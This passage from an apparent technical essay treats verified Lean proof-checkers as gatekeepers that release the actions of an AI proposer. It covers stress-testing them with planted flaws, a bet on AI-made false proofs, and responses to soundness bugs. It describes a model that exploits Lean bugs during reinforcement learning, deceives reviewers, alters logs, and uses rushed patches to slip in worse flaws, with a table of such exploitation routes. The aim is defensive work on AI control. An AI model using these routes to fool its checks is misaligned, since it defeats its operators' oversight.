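An attacker that learns from its failures breaks the assumption in a more dangerous way. Suppose exactly one of 500 candidate proofs fools the checker, and two attackers have each failed 300 times. The first picks proofs at random and forgets its failures, so it has about a 33% chance of success in its next 200 attempts. The second never retries a failed proof, so it is certain to succeed within 200 more attempts.

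Testers can get better evidence by planting flaws. They remove a different check from each of several copies of the kernel and count how many of these copies the attackers can fool. The attackers' failure against the real kernel is much stronger evidence of its security if they fooled nine out of ten damaged copies than if they fooled only one. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so even a high count doesn't prove that the real kernel has no flaws.

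Any result also applies only to the attackers who took part. Stérin's search with an AI model found nothing in Lean's official kernel in March 2026, but by August people using newer systems had found several soundness bugs there. Operators should therefore repeat the attacks whenever a much stronger model appears, even if the gatekeeper hasn't changed.

### A bet on whether a false proof can fool experts

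After the false Collatz disproof, two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, made a public bet of $256 about the next such proof. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it in the Lean community's forum, for instance because it claims an important result.
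- It is flawed, either because its statement subtly fails to say what it should or because it exploits a bug in Lean.
- Finding the flaw takes at least 48 hours.

Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years and also in cybersecurity, argues that AI models may learn to exploit flaws in Lean during training. Companies want training tasks whose results a machine can check, and he considers theorem proving the best source of them. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason to expect Lean to be an exception. He suspects this may already have happened, since it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or found some when a model in training exploited them. He thinks a model that has learned to get past both a kernel and the systems monitoring it would probably be good at deceiving human readers too. He adds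 that Rowhammer broke assumptions people had treated as facts about hardware, and that an innocent-looking tactic might corrupt memory in a way nobody has thought of.

Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them. But he doubts that a false proof would survive two days of expert attention.

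His main reason is that Lean lets people inspect a proof in many ways, and an exploit that fools the kernel usually looks wrong in some other view. When somebody writes the bad declaration from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary source code, the elaborator rejects it. A short program could apply this test to every declaration in a proof. Code that interferes with Lean's workings also has to call certain distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. An exploit of the kernel has to pass through the export file, which contains no runnable code, so experts can safely examine the file in a fresh copy of Lean. Lean also has a limited number of parts, and its developers and users together understand almost all of them, so a more capable AI system doesn't get more places to hide an exploit.

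Thomas acknowledges two weaknesses in his case. He says little about misleading theorem statements, and he worries that a small exploit could be hidden in an enormous proof.

The year had not ended by December 2026, and no published proof appears to have met the conditions. The Collatz disproof doesn't count, because it came before the bet and reviewers could see that it was a cheat. Thomas's position has improved in one respect, because he had said a verified kernel might prevent such proofs altogether, and Lean began shipping one in October.

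Max's best chance now seems to be a misleading statement or definition, because a verified kernel doesn't prevent those. In a project as large as Claude's Fermat proof, a subtly wrong definition that affects the final statement could easily go unnoticed for 48 hours.

A win for Thomas would be only limited evidence that a gatekeeper is safe, since the tank's valve moves within a minute and the experts would have two days. But some of his inspections could run automatically before each release. A gatekeeper could write every declaration back out as source code and refuse the certificate if the elaborator rejects any of it. The elaborator would then be an additional check, and as long as it runs in a separate process, an error in it could only cause a refusal.

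### What to do when somebody finds a flaw

The operators should first stop releases, even before they know whether the proposer has used the flaw. They should then save the logs and a copy of the running system, since a restart can destroy evidence of an attack. Once they have repaired the checker, they should add the bad proof to the permanent tests and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

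Next, the operators re-check every certificate that the gatekeeper accepted while it had the flaw. If the tank's gatekeeper had the flaw for 200 days and approved one action a minute, that is 288,000 certificates. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists a time of about 32 milliseconds for the official kernel on the smallest files, so one processor core could re-check certificates of that size in under three hours. The operators can re-check a certificate only if they have stored it with the exact statement, the specification and the checker's version.

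An action may have been safe even if its certificate now fails. The new version may be unable to read an old file or may wrongly refuse a valid proof. The operators should look for another proof of the same statement. If they find one, the action met the specification. If the statement is false, the gatekeeper released an action it should have blocked, and the operators have to find out what the action did and whether the proposer exploited the flaw deliberately.

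Re-checking is usually enough for mathematicians, because they can withdraw a false theorem and any results that depend on it. The Collatz disproof did no lasting damage. But withdrawing an approval can't undo the damage from a burst tank, and many other actions, such as publishing a secret or sending a payment, are just as hard to reverse. Operators can remove installed software, but it may already have copied data or changed other programs, including the gatekeeper, or altered the gatekeeper's logs. The investigation should therefore use a clean machine and logs that nobody can rewrite, and the operators should rebuild the gatekeeper from trusted copies.

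Protection against an irreversible action has to come before the action is released. Delaying it for a week would help only if somebody found the flaw during that week, and several of Lean's 2026 flaws had survived multiple software releases. A second logic, a larger safety margin or a human decision would probably protect better. Operators can also limit how much harm one approval can do, for example with a mechanical relief valve on the tank, which works even if every checker has failed.

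### How quickly to change the checker

Lean's developers had fixes for some of the 2026 flaws within hours, but a fast fix can need more work. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Breitner suggested improvements to the fix for the Collatz bug before the developers merged it. A fix for the text-handling flaw that Trail of Bits reported was ready in about 90 minutes, but part of the problem remained for days.

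Repairs need to be installed quickly because a public repair shows attackers how to get past any gatekeeper that hasn't installed it. But a procedure that lets people change the gatekeeper within hours is also an attractive target. The system being checked could reveal a real but minor flaw, perhaps through somebody it has persuaded, and offer a repair that introduces a worse one. Tired, rushed reviewers are less likely to notice the new flaw.

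| Response | Advantage | How a proposer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the gatekeeper until review is complete | Nobody can use the flaw to release another action | Reveal minor flaws one after another until the operators lose patience with stopping |
| Fall back to another checker | The plant keeps working | Reveal a flaw in one checker so that the gatekeeper relies on another that it can fool |
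| Install an urgent patch under authority given in advance | The flaw is closed within hours | Hide a new flaw in a change that few people have time to read |

Stopping is safest for the tank because a shut valve does no harm. Where stopping is dangerous, as with a reactor's cooling pump, the operators need a simple backup controller that works without the proposer.

Falling back is reasonable if at least two unaffected checkers remain and the operators have already tested them together, but it still weakens the gatekeeper. With the illustrative figures used earlier for shared and separate flaws, the chance that a proposer can fool every checker rises from 0.076 with three checkers to 0.136 with two. If only one checker remains, stopping is better.

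Urgent patches are much safer if they can only make the gatekeeper refuse more. The operators put a small filter in front of the kernel instead of changing the kernel itself. For the Collatz bug, the filter would refuse any certificate that declares a nested data type. The filter runs in its own process and can only block a file or let the original continue to the kernel unchanged. A badly written or malicious filter can therefore block good actions but can't release a bad one. This follows the same principle as letting people tighten a specification immediately but making them wait to loosen it.

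A filter works only if the dangerous files have something recognisable in common. One flaw in Lean's kernel made its results depend on earlier tests. Files that exploit this flaw would be hard to filter out, so the gatekeeper would have to stop or switch to a fallback.

For most gatekeepers, the best response is to stop at once, then restart behind a filter or with the unaffected checkers, and change the kernel only after a full review. Two people should authorise the restart, and the filter should stay in place until the reviewed repair is running. Operators should practise these steps, for instance by announcing a made-up flaw and timing how long it takes to stop releases and re-check a month of certificates.

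### What to ask for before accepting the word "tamperproof"

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, gives some idea of how much evidence a strong claim needs. It has seven levels of assurance. The developer states which threats the product resists, and an independent laboratory examines the evidence. At every level above the lowest, this evidence includes the developer's explanation of how the product protects itself from tampering and prevents anyone from bypassing it, much as Anderson required.

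At level 7, the developer must also supply a formal model of the security rules and a formal high-level design, with proofs connecting the formal descriptions. The product's internal structure must be as simple as possible. The laboratory repeats all of the developer's tests. At levels 6 and 7, it also attacks the product, which must resist attackers with what the standard calls high attack potential. Very few products reach level 7, and those that do are usually small and simple, such as a one-way data link from the Dutch company Fox-IT.

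Even level 7 leaves gaps that matter for a gatekeeper. It doesn't require a formal proof about the source code or machine code, so the proofs for seL4 and Candle go further. The developer chooses the claims to be evaluated, so a product can earn a high level for a narrow claim. The certificate covers one version in one configuration, so an urgent patch produces a program that the laboratory never evaluated. None of the seven levels requires a procedure for handling flaws found later, although developers can add one to the evaluation.

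The standard's measure of attack potential may also understate what AI can do. It rates an attack partly by the time and expertise required, and AI systems are greatly reducing both. A product that once resisted every practical attack could be broken a few years later by attacks that used to take too much time or expertise.

A reviewer who is told that a gatekeeper is tamperproof should ask for:

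1. **The exact claim.** It should name the version and configuration, say what the proposer can see and do, and list everything in the trusted computing base.
2. **An account of every route to the action.** For the tank, this means every cable, program and person that can move the valve, and what stops the proposer from using each one.
3. **The proofs and their assumptions.** The reviewer should be able to re-check the proofs with other software and see whether they cover the source code, the machine code or only a design.
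4. **Test results that outsiders have reproduced.** These should cover the whole path from submission to action, and include valid certificates as well as bad ones.
5. **A report on the attacks.** It should say who or what attacked the gatekeeper, with how much time, compute and inside knowledge, and how many planted flaws they found.
6. **Evidence that the running program is the reviewed one.** Matching builds from several organisations would do, along with signed records of every change to the checker and the specification.
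7. **The plan for a flaw, and the record of a drill.** The record should show how long the operators took to stop releases and re-check old certificates.
8. **The conditions that end the claim.** These should include any change to the gatekeeper and the arrival of a much more capable attacker.
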